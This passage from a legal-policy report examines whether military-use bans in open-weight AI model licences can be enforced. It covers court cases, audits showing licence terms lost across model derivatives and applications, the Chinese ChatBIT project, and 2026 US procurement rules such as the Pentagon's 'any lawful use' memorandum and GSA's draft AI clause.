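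A Californian case is testing whether people outside the contract can also enforce it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, bought Vizio televisions containing software under a public licence that requires manufacturers to supply the source code. It sued in 2021 as a buyer, since it had not written the software. Interim rulings in 2023 favoured the idea that recipients can enforce such licences, according to heise's *Court causes confusion about open source*. But DLA Piper (2026) described the question as undecided that January, and PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* reported that a jury would begin hearing the case on 10 August.

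A win for the Conservancy would not necessarily help a peace group enforce a ban on use in weapons, because such a ban gives no particular person anything to claim. The licence on the television software entitles recipients, including the Conservancy, to the source code.

Other laws offer developers little help. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the federal anti-hacking statute applies, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people with lawful access to a computer system do not break that law just by misusing what they find there. Trade secret law is poorly suited to protecting files that the developer has published.

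### What a court could order

If the model was free, a developer that wins in court will usually have little or no loss to recover. Contract damages are meant to put the developer in the position it would have been in if the user had kept the promise, and an army that breaches the licence takes no sale from the developer and adds nothing to its costs. The developer could argue that the publicity drove away customers or staff, but it would have to prove how many left and why. The licence could also set a fixed sum for each breach, but courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that works as a punishment rather than an estimate of the loss.

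Damages can be easier to recover for copyright infringement than for breach of contract, because American courts can award statutory damages without proof of loss. This applies only if the owner registered the work in time, and to register model weights, a developer would first have to persuade the Copyright Office that a human authored them.

A developer that cares more about the use than the money would value an injunction, a court order to stop, more than damages. To get one, it has to show harm that money cannot repair, which is easier when the loss is so hard to measure. In Jacobsen, the trial court refused an injunction because a breach of contract creates no presumption of such harm. Copyright owners did enjoy that presumption at the time, but courts have since largely abandoned it. A judge would also consider the public interest, and a defence ministry would no doubt argue that national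 security required it to keep the system.

An injunction also works only if the court can enforce it against the defendant. A defence contractor with offices in California would probably obey one, but the Chinese researchers who made ChatBIT would have little reason to. If Meta sued in the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act would protect a foreign state and its armed forces from most claims. The act has an exception for commercial activity, and Meta could argue that accepting a software licence is commercial, but China would answer that gathering intelligence is a job for governments. American copyright law also generally does not cover copying abroad. Even if Meta won, it could not seize military property to collect the judgment.

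Meta could sue in China instead, but it would be asking a Chinese court to restrain the People's Liberation Army, and the army would control the evidence. DeepSeek would have much the same problem in Hangzhou if it tried to enforce its 2023 ban against the army. Claims against the US government follow separate rules.

### A licence that loses its terms

An example shows how these rules combine. A laboratory in California releases a model's weights under a RAIL licence that bans use in weapons and requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the ban. A startup clicks to accept the licence, fine-tunes the model to recognise vehicles from the air, and posts the result online under the MIT licence. A weapons maker downloads the startup's version and builds it into an attack drone.

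| Claim | If copyright protects the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory against startup | Infringement, for distributing an adapted copy without the required terms; also breach of contract | Breach of contract, with little provable loss |
| Laboratory against weapons maker | Infringement, for copying the weights without a valid licence | Probably none, since the weapons maker agreed to nothing |
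| Startup against weapons maker | None, since the MIT licence allows any use | None, for the same reason |
| Person injured by the drone, relying on the RAIL licence | Probably none | Probably none |

If copyright protects the weights, the weapons maker is in a worse legal position after downloading the startup's copy than if it had accepted the laboratory's licence and broken it. As a licensee, it could have argued under MDY that putting the model in a drone breached the contract without infringing copyright. Without a valid licence, its download is an unauthorised copy, whatever it does with the model afterwards. It could say it trusted the startup's MIT notice, but good faith may only reduce the damages.

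If copyright does not protect the weights, the laboratory can sue only the startup. A judge might order the startup to take down its version, but the copy in the drone would remain. The laboratory could also accuse the weapons maker of inducing a breach of contract if the weapons maker had asked the startup to remove the terms. That claim is uncertain, because courts in AI cases have held that copyright law overrides some claims for business interference.

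The laboratory's quickest step would be to send a takedown notice to the site hosting the startup's version. American copyright law provides for these notices, and a site may comply without checking whether copyright protects model weights. Meta sent such notices in 2023 to have unofficial copies of its first Llama model removed. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests.

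### What a weak licence can still do

Henderson and Lemley think some restrictions might be enforceable. A term has the best chance if it is specific, has little to do with copying, and binds someone who clearly accepted it, in a court that follows the *ProCD* approach. By that standard, a ban on installing a model in a missile's guidance system should be easier to enforce than a general duty to avoid harm. Preemption is also less likely if a term requires payment for certain uses, although such a term would charge for those uses rather than ban them. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses and developers to rely more on technical measures. They argue that legislation goes through a political process, whereas companies write licence terms for their own reasons. They also worry that the terms deter honest researchers from testing models for safety flaws without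 stopping people who act in bad faith.

Defenders of responsible-use licences reply that waiting for legislation leaves a gap. McDuff and colleagues argue that AI changes faster than governments can regulate it, and that a developer may know of a weakness in its own model that a general law would miss. For example, a translation model good enough for tourists may be dangerous with medical documents. They also say that developers may want their own limits where regulation is weak or absent. This applies to military AI. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Waiting for a statute is also a poor alternative if the government that would pass it is the developer's customer.

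The licences also affect people who would never end up in court. Henderson and Lemley accept that companies may comply to avoid a long lawsuit, and cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel obliged to keep contracts even when the law would not enforce them. An arms company with a cautious legal department might well avoid a model with a military ban. It could instead use one under Apache or MIT terms, so it would lose little by complying unless the restricted model was much better.

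McDuff and colleagues observe that developers often see only two alternatives to a restrictive licence, releasing the model with no conditions or not releasing it at all. If a developer would otherwise have released the model without conditions, even a weak ban is some improvement. But if it would have kept the weights private, and published them only because the licence seemed to make this safe, the unenforceable ban has made the model easier for armies to get.

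Many open-source developers object to the restrictions even where they would work. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) explains that their movement values the freedom to use software for any purpose. Chae and colleagues nevertheless want developers to replace ordinary open-source licences for models with licences that are written for weights and include the usage policy. This would remove conflicts like the one between Qwen's policy and its Apache licence, and give people who download from the official page clear notice of the rules. It would not give the laboratory in the example a contract with the weapons maker, which saw only the startup's MIT notice.

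## What happens to the restrictions after a model is downloaded

Several research groups have measured how often licence terms go missing on Hugging Face and on GitHub, where programmers publish the applications they build with models. They found that restrictive terms are often lost, especially when a model becomes part of an application. Most of the popular models have no ban on military use in the first place.

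### How many models have a military clause

McDuff and colleagues counted licences by the label each uploader declares on Hugging Face. The share held by RAIL licences rose from 1 per cent in September 2022 to 24 per cent in January 2024. Image generators were the largest group, because Stable Diffusion had adopted a RAIL licence. By downloads, RAIL licences ranked only fourth.

The follow-up study, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, covered 1.7 million models in 2025. About 650,000 of them had a licence, and 12.1 per cent of those, or roughly 79,000 models, had licences with behavioural-use clauses. The number of models with such clauses had grown since the earlier study, but their share had halved. The share probably fell by more than that, because the later count also included the licences for Llama and Gemma (Google's open-weight family), which are not strictly RAIL licences.

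Downloads are a better guide to what people use. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's own download records and checked the licences of 2,875 leading models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. The share of downloads that were of models with an acceptable use policy fell from 14.5 per cent in 2023 to 9.7 per cent in 2025. Another 31.2 per cent of the 2025 downloads were of models with no documented licence.

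Few behavioural-use clauses concern the military. McDuff and colleagues compared seven licences, of which apparently only three have military terms: Meta's for Llama 2, the Allen Institute for AI's ImpACT licences, and the licence for GRID, a robotics platform. The OpenRAIL licences of BLOOM, a language model, and StarCoder, a model that writes code, have none. The number of models with behavioural-use clauses is therefore a poor estimate of the number with military bans.

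Developers who choose their own licence terms seldom ban military use either. *New Tools* reports on a website, run by its researchers, that assembles a RAIL licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Users made 308 licences there between March 2024 and May 2025, and the clauses on warfare and on death or injury were among those they chose least. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text generator killing anyone, and expect more interest in these clauses as AI moves into robots.

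Few well-known models now ban military use. Meta's policy for Llama 3 prohibits military applications (RSIS, 2025). DeepSeek banned military use of V3 but released its next major model, R1, under the MIT license, which has no such ban.

| Models | Licence | Military ban in the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 | Meta's own | Yes, but Meta exempts American defence work |
| DeepSeek V3, as first released | DeepSeek's own | Yes |
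| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | No |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0 | No |
| Mistral, IBM's Granite, Microsoft's Phi | Ordinary open-source licences | No |
| BLOOM, StarCoder | OpenRAIL | No |

The market has also moved towards models without a ban on military use, so an army can now get a capable open-weight model without breaking any licence. Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers' share of downloads reached 17.1 per cent in the year to August 2025, passing the American share of 15.8 per cent, and that DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14 per cent. By January 2026, Qwen models made up 19 per cent of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined.

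### How the terms get lost

Someone who fine-tunes a model and posts the result chooses a licence label for it, which may differ from the original's. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared the labels in 320,065 pairs of an original and a modified model and found that 15 per cent had changed. This is an average over all licences, including Apache models that stayed under Apache, so the rate may well be higher for restrictive licences.

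Most licence changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, to more permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, to include the agreement. Yet when the licence label on a Gemma model changed, it usually became Apache or MIT, neither of which restricts how the model is used. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Documentation for modified models is also about half as long as the original's, which leaves fewer places where a later user might come across the terms.

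In a second study, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined longer chains of modified models. They collected 317,133 language models, found that more than half lacked a licence label, and trained a program to predict the missing labels from each model's configuration file and tags. Filling in these labels raised the measured share of incompatible licence patterns along the chains from 34.8 to 36.8 per cent. The second figure is rough because the program predicted licences correctly only about 79 per cent of the time. About a fifth of the incompatible patterns went from a licence with AI-specific restrictions to an ordinary one.

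Neither study separates military terms from other restrictions. Llama 2 comes closest to a direct test, because its policy bans military use. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) reports that about 4 per cent of the licence conflicts between models and their base models involved models labelled Apache but built on Llama 2. That figure does not measure the proportion of Llama 2's descendants that lost the ban.

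A model can also inherit terms that its developer did not write. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training other companies' models, including Llama, on R1's outputs. According to Chae and colleagues, these smaller models fall under both the MIT licence and the terms of the model they were built on. A user could therefore be free to use the full-size R1 for military purposes but not a smaller version based on Llama.

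Many people no longer download models from the original developer. Longpre and colleagues describe new intermediaries that convert models to other formats or compress them to run on cheaper computers. Three such groups accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads in the most recent year. Anyone who downloads from an intermediary depends on it to pass on the model's terms.

### From model to application

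Licence restrictions appear to be lost most often when programmers build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for code that uses any of 9,112 popular models, and checked that the code loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. They judged that 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and an application conflicted with the model's licence. Only 0.4 per cent of the applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that type.

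The conflict rate depends heavily on how a conflict is defined. Jewitt and colleagues required an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code had a different licence. The rate was only 3.2 per cent under a European Union compatibility table designed for ordinary software.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. Applications kept the model's AI-specific licence in 4.2 per cent of cases. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence label.

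These figures count cases where the licence label was lost, which does not always mean the licence was broken. Applications on GitHub often download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them, instead of including a copy. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on that code has not necessarily relicensed the model, and the weights still come from the model's own page. But a company that checks only the application's licence would find no sign of a ban.

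Much of the loss probably comes from carelessness. The MIT and Apache licences require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notices. Yet Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8 per cent of models labelled with such licences lacked the full licence text. Where a model did have the proper notices, only 5.75 per cent of applications preserved them. If programmers routinely drop terms that are so easy to keep, a missing military clause is weak evidence that anyone wanted to evade it.

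Better software could prevent some of these mistakes. The 2025 audit included a prototype that could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications. Such a tool would help a programmer who had overlooked a ban, but it would not stop an army that knowingly ignored it.

### Military tools built on open-weight models

ChatBIT, the Chinese intelligence tool based on Llama, is the best-documented case of a military project using a model against its developer's terms. Six researchers from three institutions described it in a June 2024 paper, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024). Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The tool was also meant to provide reliable information for operational decisions.

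The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogues. The Japan Times identifies the model as Llama 2, while The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it only Llama-13B, which could mean the first generation. The version determines which of Meta's licences applied, though Meta objected in any case. The published accounts describe potential military uses but do not establish that the army deployed ChatBIT.

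As far as published accounts show, Meta did not discover the project through its own monitoring. Reuters found it because the researchers had published their work and named the model they used. Asked about keeping China away from such technology, William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Pomfret and Pang, "No, I don't see how you can."

*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI made by training a Llama model to answer defence questions. Meta's exemption for American defence work covers this kind of project.

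Newer projects can avoid Meta's terms. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes a military version of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under Apache 2.0. In China, Norinco's DeepSeek-powered vehicle and the procurement request for a DeepSeek-based command system suggest that the armed forces and their suppliers are turning to domestic models. *Sovereign Large Language Models* speculates that later versions of ChatBIT may use Qwen, whose usual licence would allow military use.

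### Why violations are hard to find

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* describes three ways open-source developers look for licence violations: code-scanning programs, manual reviews, and reports from the public. A scan can find a restricted model in a company's software, but is much less useful for establishing what the company uses the model for, because the same code might count vehicles for a traffic department or an artillery unit. Large companies that release models may have staff to investigate, but university laboratories usually do not.

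Developers could help make a model traceable by building in a fingerprint, a hidden response that identifies the model even after someone has renamed it, or a watermark that marks its outputs. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta also requires anyone who uses Llama 4 to train a new model and distributes that model to begin its name with "Llama". The rule makes a model's origin obvious when people follow it, but anyone hiding a military project would have a strong reason to ignore it.

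Even a reliable fingerprint has to be checked against the suspect model or its outputs. Outsiders can't examine either when an armed force runs a model on a classified network, and audits of Hugging Face and GitHub miss the model because the force posts nothing there. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they overrepresent researchers who publish. If ChatBIT's makers had not named their base model, Meta might never have learned that they used it.

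*New Tools* predicts that some developers will try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks, because they cannot track how the models are used. This would not require monitoring users. It suits a narrow restriction better than a total military ban, however, because much military work resembles civilian work. A model that could not summarise an army's supply reports, for example, would also be of little use to a haulage company.

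### The open-source objection

The open source movement objects to restrictions on use, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour. A licence that forbids use in weapons or genetic research therefore does not qualify. The organisation rejects Llama's claim to be open source partly because of such restrictions.

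One practical argument for this rule is that software combines many components. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, the finished product would have to comply with all of them, and some combinations would be impossible. The GPL, a widely used licence that requires modified versions to stay free, does not let anyone add restrictions. A developer who relies on GPL code may therefore be unable to release the result under an OpenRAIL licence, as McDuff and colleagues note. The Allen Institute for AI first published Dolma, a collection of training text, under an ImpACT licence. It later moved Dolma to an ordinary open-data licence, which allowed it to release its OLMo models under Apache 2.0.

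Another objection concerns who makes the rules. Chae and colleagues cite the researcher Kevin Klyman's view that private restrictions are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on generating child abuse material meets the last condition, but a total ban on military use does not, since almost every country has armed forces and many citizens want them to be well equipped. A ban on weapons that kill without a human decision is more likely to have broad public support.

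Supporters of the clauses reply that law-abiding companies may still obey them. Chae and colleagues argue that usage policies set shared expectations. They also argue that hosting sites could reinforce them by making people acknowledge the terms before downloading and by removing models linked to repeated misuse.

The reply is plausible, but the audits cannot test it because they count only what people have posted. Chae and colleagues propose comparing misuse across models with stronger and weaker rules, but concede that it would be difficult to prove the rules caused any difference. Meta's exemption for American defence work offers another possible test. If the ban had been deterring contractors, their use of Llama should have risen after Meta lifted it for them, and risen faster than their use of models that never had a ban. Researchers would need the contractors' internal records to check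 this.

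## When the customer is a government

An armed force that buys access to a model signs a contract, unlike one that downloads a model, which may never have agreed to any terms. If the customer is the US government, federal procurement law largely decides what happens when it breaks the contract's terms. The law usually requires the vendor to keep supplying the product during the dispute and provides for compensation afterwards. In 2026 the Trump administration also set out to keep vendors' restrictions out of these contracts.

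### How a restriction enters a contract

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a set of standard clauses and procedures. Part 12 covers products that companies also sell on the open market. It has long required agencies to buy commercial software under the licence the vendor customarily offers the public, provided the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, the DFARS, has had the same default in section 227.7202. A usage policy in a vendor's ordinary licence can therefore become part of a defence contract without special negotiation.

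The default has exceptions for terms that conflict with federal law and for terms that do not meet the government's needs. Agencies routinely use the first to strike out terms such as an open-ended promise to cover the vendor's legal costs, because officials may not commit money that Congress has not approved. A ban on mass surveillance does not conflict with federal law. The second exception is more useful to the Pentagon, which can decide that software with a usage policy does not meet its needs.

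The vendor also has to make its policy part of the contract. An analyst who clicks "I agree" generally cannot bind the government, because only authorised contracting officers can. The standard terms of the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many purchases for other agencies, also prevent a vendor from making material changes to its licence after the sale unless the government agrees. Under those terms, a weapons ban that the vendor adds to its website after the sale does not restrict the government customer without that agreement.

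Even a properly included licence ranks below other parts of a standard commercial contract when terms conflict. The schedule describing what the government is buying comes first, and clauses on matters such as payment and disputes also outrank the licence. For example, if the schedule orders "analysis of commercial location data" and the licence forbids mass surveillance, the agency can argue that the schedule prevails.

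These rules are changing. According to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, the Pentagon began rewriting its supplement in December 2025 and put interim versions into effect on 1 February 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow.

Many AI deals fall outside the FAR. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an Other Transaction agreement, a type of defence contract that Congress created partly to attract companies unwilling to deal with the usual rules. The vendor's licence does not apply by default under such an agreement, so use is restricted only if the parties write a restriction in. A vendor with a strong product could negotiate a right to suspend the service after a breach, but one in a hurry might sign without any procedure for complaints. Tillipman points out that OpenAI has called its arrangement an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without specifying its legal form,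 which makes it hard to know what OpenAI could do about a breach.

| | Standard commercial contract | Other Transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's usual licence | Applies by default, with exceptions | Applies if the parties include it |
| Service during a dispute | Vendor usually has to continue | As agreed |
| Who decides the dispute | Contracting officer, then a board or court | As agreed; a court's power to hear it may be uncertain |
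| Government's right to end it early | At any time | As agreed |
| Vendor's right to end it early | Very limited | As agreed |

### A dispute, step by step

Suppose an agency buys a year's access to a model under a standard commercial contract, and the licence forbids mass surveillance of Americans. Three months later the vendor learns that analysts are using the model to match location records from every phone in a city.

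The vendor first takes its objection to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. The officer might agree and tell the analysts to stop. If the officer replies that the analysts' work is not "mass surveillance", the vendor usually has to keep the service running while the two sides argue. GSA's standard terms require a software supplier that thinks an agency has broken its licence to pursue a legal claim while it continues to perform, and don't allow it to suspend the agency's rights on its own authority.

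In principle, a contractor can stop work if the government commits a material breach, meaning a breach of an essential part of the contract. This is risky because if a judge later decides that the breach was minor, or that there was none, the contractor is in default and the government can charge it for the extra cost of a replacement.

The vendor's next step is to submit a formal claim under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 to the same contracting officer who rejected its objection. If the claim is for more than $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide it or to name a date for a decision. The vendor can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within twelve months. The one-year subscription may well expire before anyone rules on the surveillance.

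Boards of contract appeals and the Court of Federal Claims mostly award money, and the vendor would find it hard to prove a loss when the agency had paid the full price. The vendor could also ask for an interpretation of a contract term, which would suit it better. A ruling that the location matching was mass surveillance would embarrass the agency and improve the vendor's negotiating position in later contracts, but the agency would still have the information it had learned about the city's residents.

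Secrecy could prevent even that ruling. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over the Navy's cancelled A-12 stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from deciding a contractor's defence, the court should leave the parties in the position they were in before the suit. A vendor complaining about targeting or intelligence work might need classified records to prove its case, and the government could refuse to produce them.

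This procedure does not apply automatically to an Other Transaction agreement, because the Contract Disputes Act does not cover such agreements, according to the Pentagon guide that Tillipman cites. The parties may write the same steps into their agreement, but they don't have to.

### Ending the contract

The government can terminate a standard contract "for convenience" at almost any time, without showing that the vendor did anything wrong. It pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the vendor expected to make on the remaining work. If the vendor fails to perform, the government can terminate for default and claim damages.

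The vendor has no equivalent right to end the contract for its own convenience. It can wait for the contract to expire, but many contracts let the government extend them for years at prices fixed in advance. The standard commercial terms require both sides to agree to changes in writing, so the Pentagon cannot delete a use restriction on its own partway through such a contract, although it can threaten to end the contract.

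A negotiated agreement can give the vendor a right to terminate, as OpenAI says its contract does. But enforcing a use restriction by termination withdraws the product from every user. A vendor that discovered one unit misusing its model would also have to cut off translators and supply clerks, and give up the revenue from all of them.

### Copyright and section 1498

A software company can ask a court to stop a private infringer from copying its software, but generally not the US government, which can be sued only where Congress has consented. For copyright infringement, Congress consented only to suits for damages, in section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code. The owner's exclusive remedy is to sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation".

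The section also covers contractors that infringe for the government with its authorisation or consent, so a vendor cannot avoid it by seeking an injunction against the integrator. It excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, which might leave a vendor with no remedy for copies made at an overseas base.

In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit quoted an earlier description of infringement by the government as "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license". For a vendor that wanted to forbid a use, this is close to the opposite of a remedy, because the government can continue the use and pay for the permission the vendor refused to give.

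The payment depends on what the owner lost, not on what the use was worth to the government. If the owner cannot show lost sales, the court imagines the two sides negotiating a licence and awards the price they would likely have agreed on. Courts developed this method in a case about a sculptor whose Korean War memorial appeared on a postage stamp. The method suits use restrictions poorly because it assumes that the parties reached a deal. A developer that would not license its model for weapons at any price would still receive the market price of a licence. The alternative is the minimum statutory award of $750 per work.

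### What the Navy paid Bitmanagement

Bitmanagement, a German company, made BS Contact Geo, a program for displaying three-dimensional scenes. The Navy used it to view its bases in virtual reality. Between 2006 and 2012 it bought 119 copies through a reseller for a total of $36,480.

In 2013 the Navy began installing the program across its network, eventually putting it on more than 429,000 computers. Bitmanagement had accepted wide installation because the Navy agreed to use a tracking program, Flexera, to cap the number of simultaneous users at the number of licences bought. Flexera failed to impose the cap. Bitmanagement sued for copyright infringement in July 2016.

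The trial court ruled for the Navy in September 2019 because the parties' dealings had given the Navy an implied licence to copy the program. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that the licence existed, but held that tracking with Flexera was a condition of it and that the Navy had infringed by copying without meeting that condition. Crowell & Moring's *Stopped in its Tracks* (2021) gives the number of copies as 429,604, while the later damages ruling used 429,567.

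Bitmanagement asked for $200 for every copy:

429,567 × $200 = $85,913,400

The trial court instead asked what licence the two sides would have negotiated in 2013. Navy records led it to 597 individual users at $200 each. It added 100 floating licences, which any computer can use but only one at a time, at $350 each:

(597 × $200) + (100 × $350) = $154,400

The trial court made this award in November 2022, and the Federal Circuit upheld it on 7 January 2025, eight and a half years after Bitmanagement sued. Before compensation for the delay, which the company also received, the award was about 0.18 per cent of its claim, or 36 cents for each copy.

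Some of this was particular to Bitmanagement. Its revenue was falling, it had sold other customers licences with unlimited downloads, and it insisted on a price per copy without offering the court another calculation. A vendor with a healthier business and better evidence could expect more. Bitmanagement also had to rely on its opponent's records. The Navy had usage logs for only two of the three years, and only for use with one Navy platform. For the missing year, the court used the highest annual figure it had.

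A use restriction would probably fare worse in court than Bitmanagement's licence did. The Flexera condition limited how widely the Navy could copy the program, and copyright law covers copying. A ban on surveillance is more like the ban on bots in World of Warcraft, and breaking it would probably not be copyright infringement. Section 1498 would then not apply, and the vendor would have only its contract claim. Wilson (2025), in *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*, advises software contractors to negotiate their terms carefully and make sure they can enforce them. Bitmanagement would have gained far more from a working tracking program than from its lawsuit.

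British law also keeps a vendor from stopping the government, but it more explicitly offers another remedy. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 bars courts from granting an injunction against the Crown in an ordinary private claim, but allows them to declare the parties' rights instead. If the Ministry of Defence used a model for a purpose the contract forbade, the vendor could win a public ruling that the ministry was in breach, but would have to rely on ministers to respect it.

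### The memorandum of 9 January

Until 2026 the default favoured the vendor's terms, though the remedies for a breach were weak. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth set out to reverse that default. He gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. The existing rules left room for this because the Pentagon could say that a licence with extra restrictions did not meet its needs.

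Tillipman points to a second instruction, for the Pentagon to choose models "free from usage policy constraints" that could interfere with lawful military work. This could cover the vendor's filters and the model's refusals as well as the contract. Suppose a contract permits any lawful use but also lets the vendor run its safety filters, and a filter blocks a lawful request. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail, and thinks the memorandum suggests the Pentagon would favor the one permitting any lawful use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

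The memorandum does not seem to have become a formal regulation. It is an order to Pentagon officials, and it binds a vendor only when the vendor signs a contract with the new language. According to LexBlog, the Pentagon had not released that language when it announced the plan. Federal law generally requires an agency to publish a procurement policy for comment before it takes effect if the policy would significantly affect contractors. A vendor could sue, arguing that the Pentagon should have done so here, but it would risk losing the Pentagon's business to competitors.

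The Pentagon has not needed a regulation so far, because most of the large AI suppliers had accepted its terms in negotiation by May 2026. A future defence secretary could withdraw the memorandum as quickly as Hegseth issued it, but contracts already signed would keep the clause until both sides changed it or the contract ended.

### GSA's draft clause

GSA proposed a similar rule for the contracts it manages, which mainly serve civilian agencies. On 6 March 2026, it published draft clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The clause would have overridden any conflicting usage policy because it would have counted as part of the schedule of supplies and services, the highest-ranking part of the contract.

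The draft also said that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but it did not oblige anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. Suppose an agency asked a model to rank the organisers of a protest by influence. The vendor would have had to remove a separate filter that blocked the request, but would not have had to retrain a model that declined because of its training. But the ban on refusals applied to the whole system, so the agency could still have complained that it had not received what it paid for.

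Another provision let vendor staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to incidents, which would have made a forbidden use harder to notice. But the government and the vendor could also agree to change the licence terms for a particular order, so a vendor with enough bargaining power could have restored its restrictions one order at a time.

Contractors objected to the clause. GSA first postponed it and extended the comment period to 3 April, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported, and then narrowed the licence in a revised draft published on 17 June. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the new licence covers only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and the commercially available features of the model.

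This is much closer to how companies normally sell software. An agency that ordered a model to summarise benefit claims could not cite the clause to justify using it for surveillance. A vendor could also argue that its usual safeguards are part of the product's commercially available functionality. That argument would be weaker if GSA kept its ban on refusals, and Venable's list of changes does not mention that ban.

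The clause was still a proposal when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it on 20 July. GSA was taking comments until 3 August, and there is no sign that it has issued a final version since.

### The president's memorandum of 5 June

While GSA was softening its clause, President Trump set a stricter policy for national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on.

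This goes further than "any lawful use", which concerns what the vendor may forbid. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, even after giving up the right to do so. An agency that took the wording literally would want a copy of the model on government computers, where the vendor could neither monitor nor interrupt it.

The memorandum also tells agencies to terminate contracts, including subcontracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reads this provision as aimed at companies that try to restrict government use, and the former officials he interviewed agreed. The wording leaves some room for dispute, because a vendor that asked for a restriction once and accepted a refusal has hardly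 shown a repeated pattern. Termination for default would also be difficult if the vendor had met every obligation in its contract, though termination for convenience would not.

Agencies can waive the rule for up to a year at a time when they need a company's product. Freedberg gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the NSA was reportedly using. The waiver implies that some restrictions may be tolerable when the model is good enough.

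The memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. But it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so neither a vendor nor a person under surveillance could sue under it. It also orders Hegseth to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, so a vendor whose contract relies on that directive would need to know which version applies.

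### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress makes most of its military AI policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives its autonomous weapons directive, and to finish a framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). An earlier act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. These provisions help Congress find out what the Pentagon is doing, but they don't give vendors a right to restrict what the Pentagon does.

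The fiscal 2027 bills would regulate military AI more directly. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. This would include software that proposes targets to an officer, which most vendors' weapons bans don't cover. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House version also requires procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

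The Senate committee's version, approved on 10 June, sets out more of the rules itself. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. It also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would therefore standardise oversight of such weapons rather than ban them, as Anthropic's policy did.

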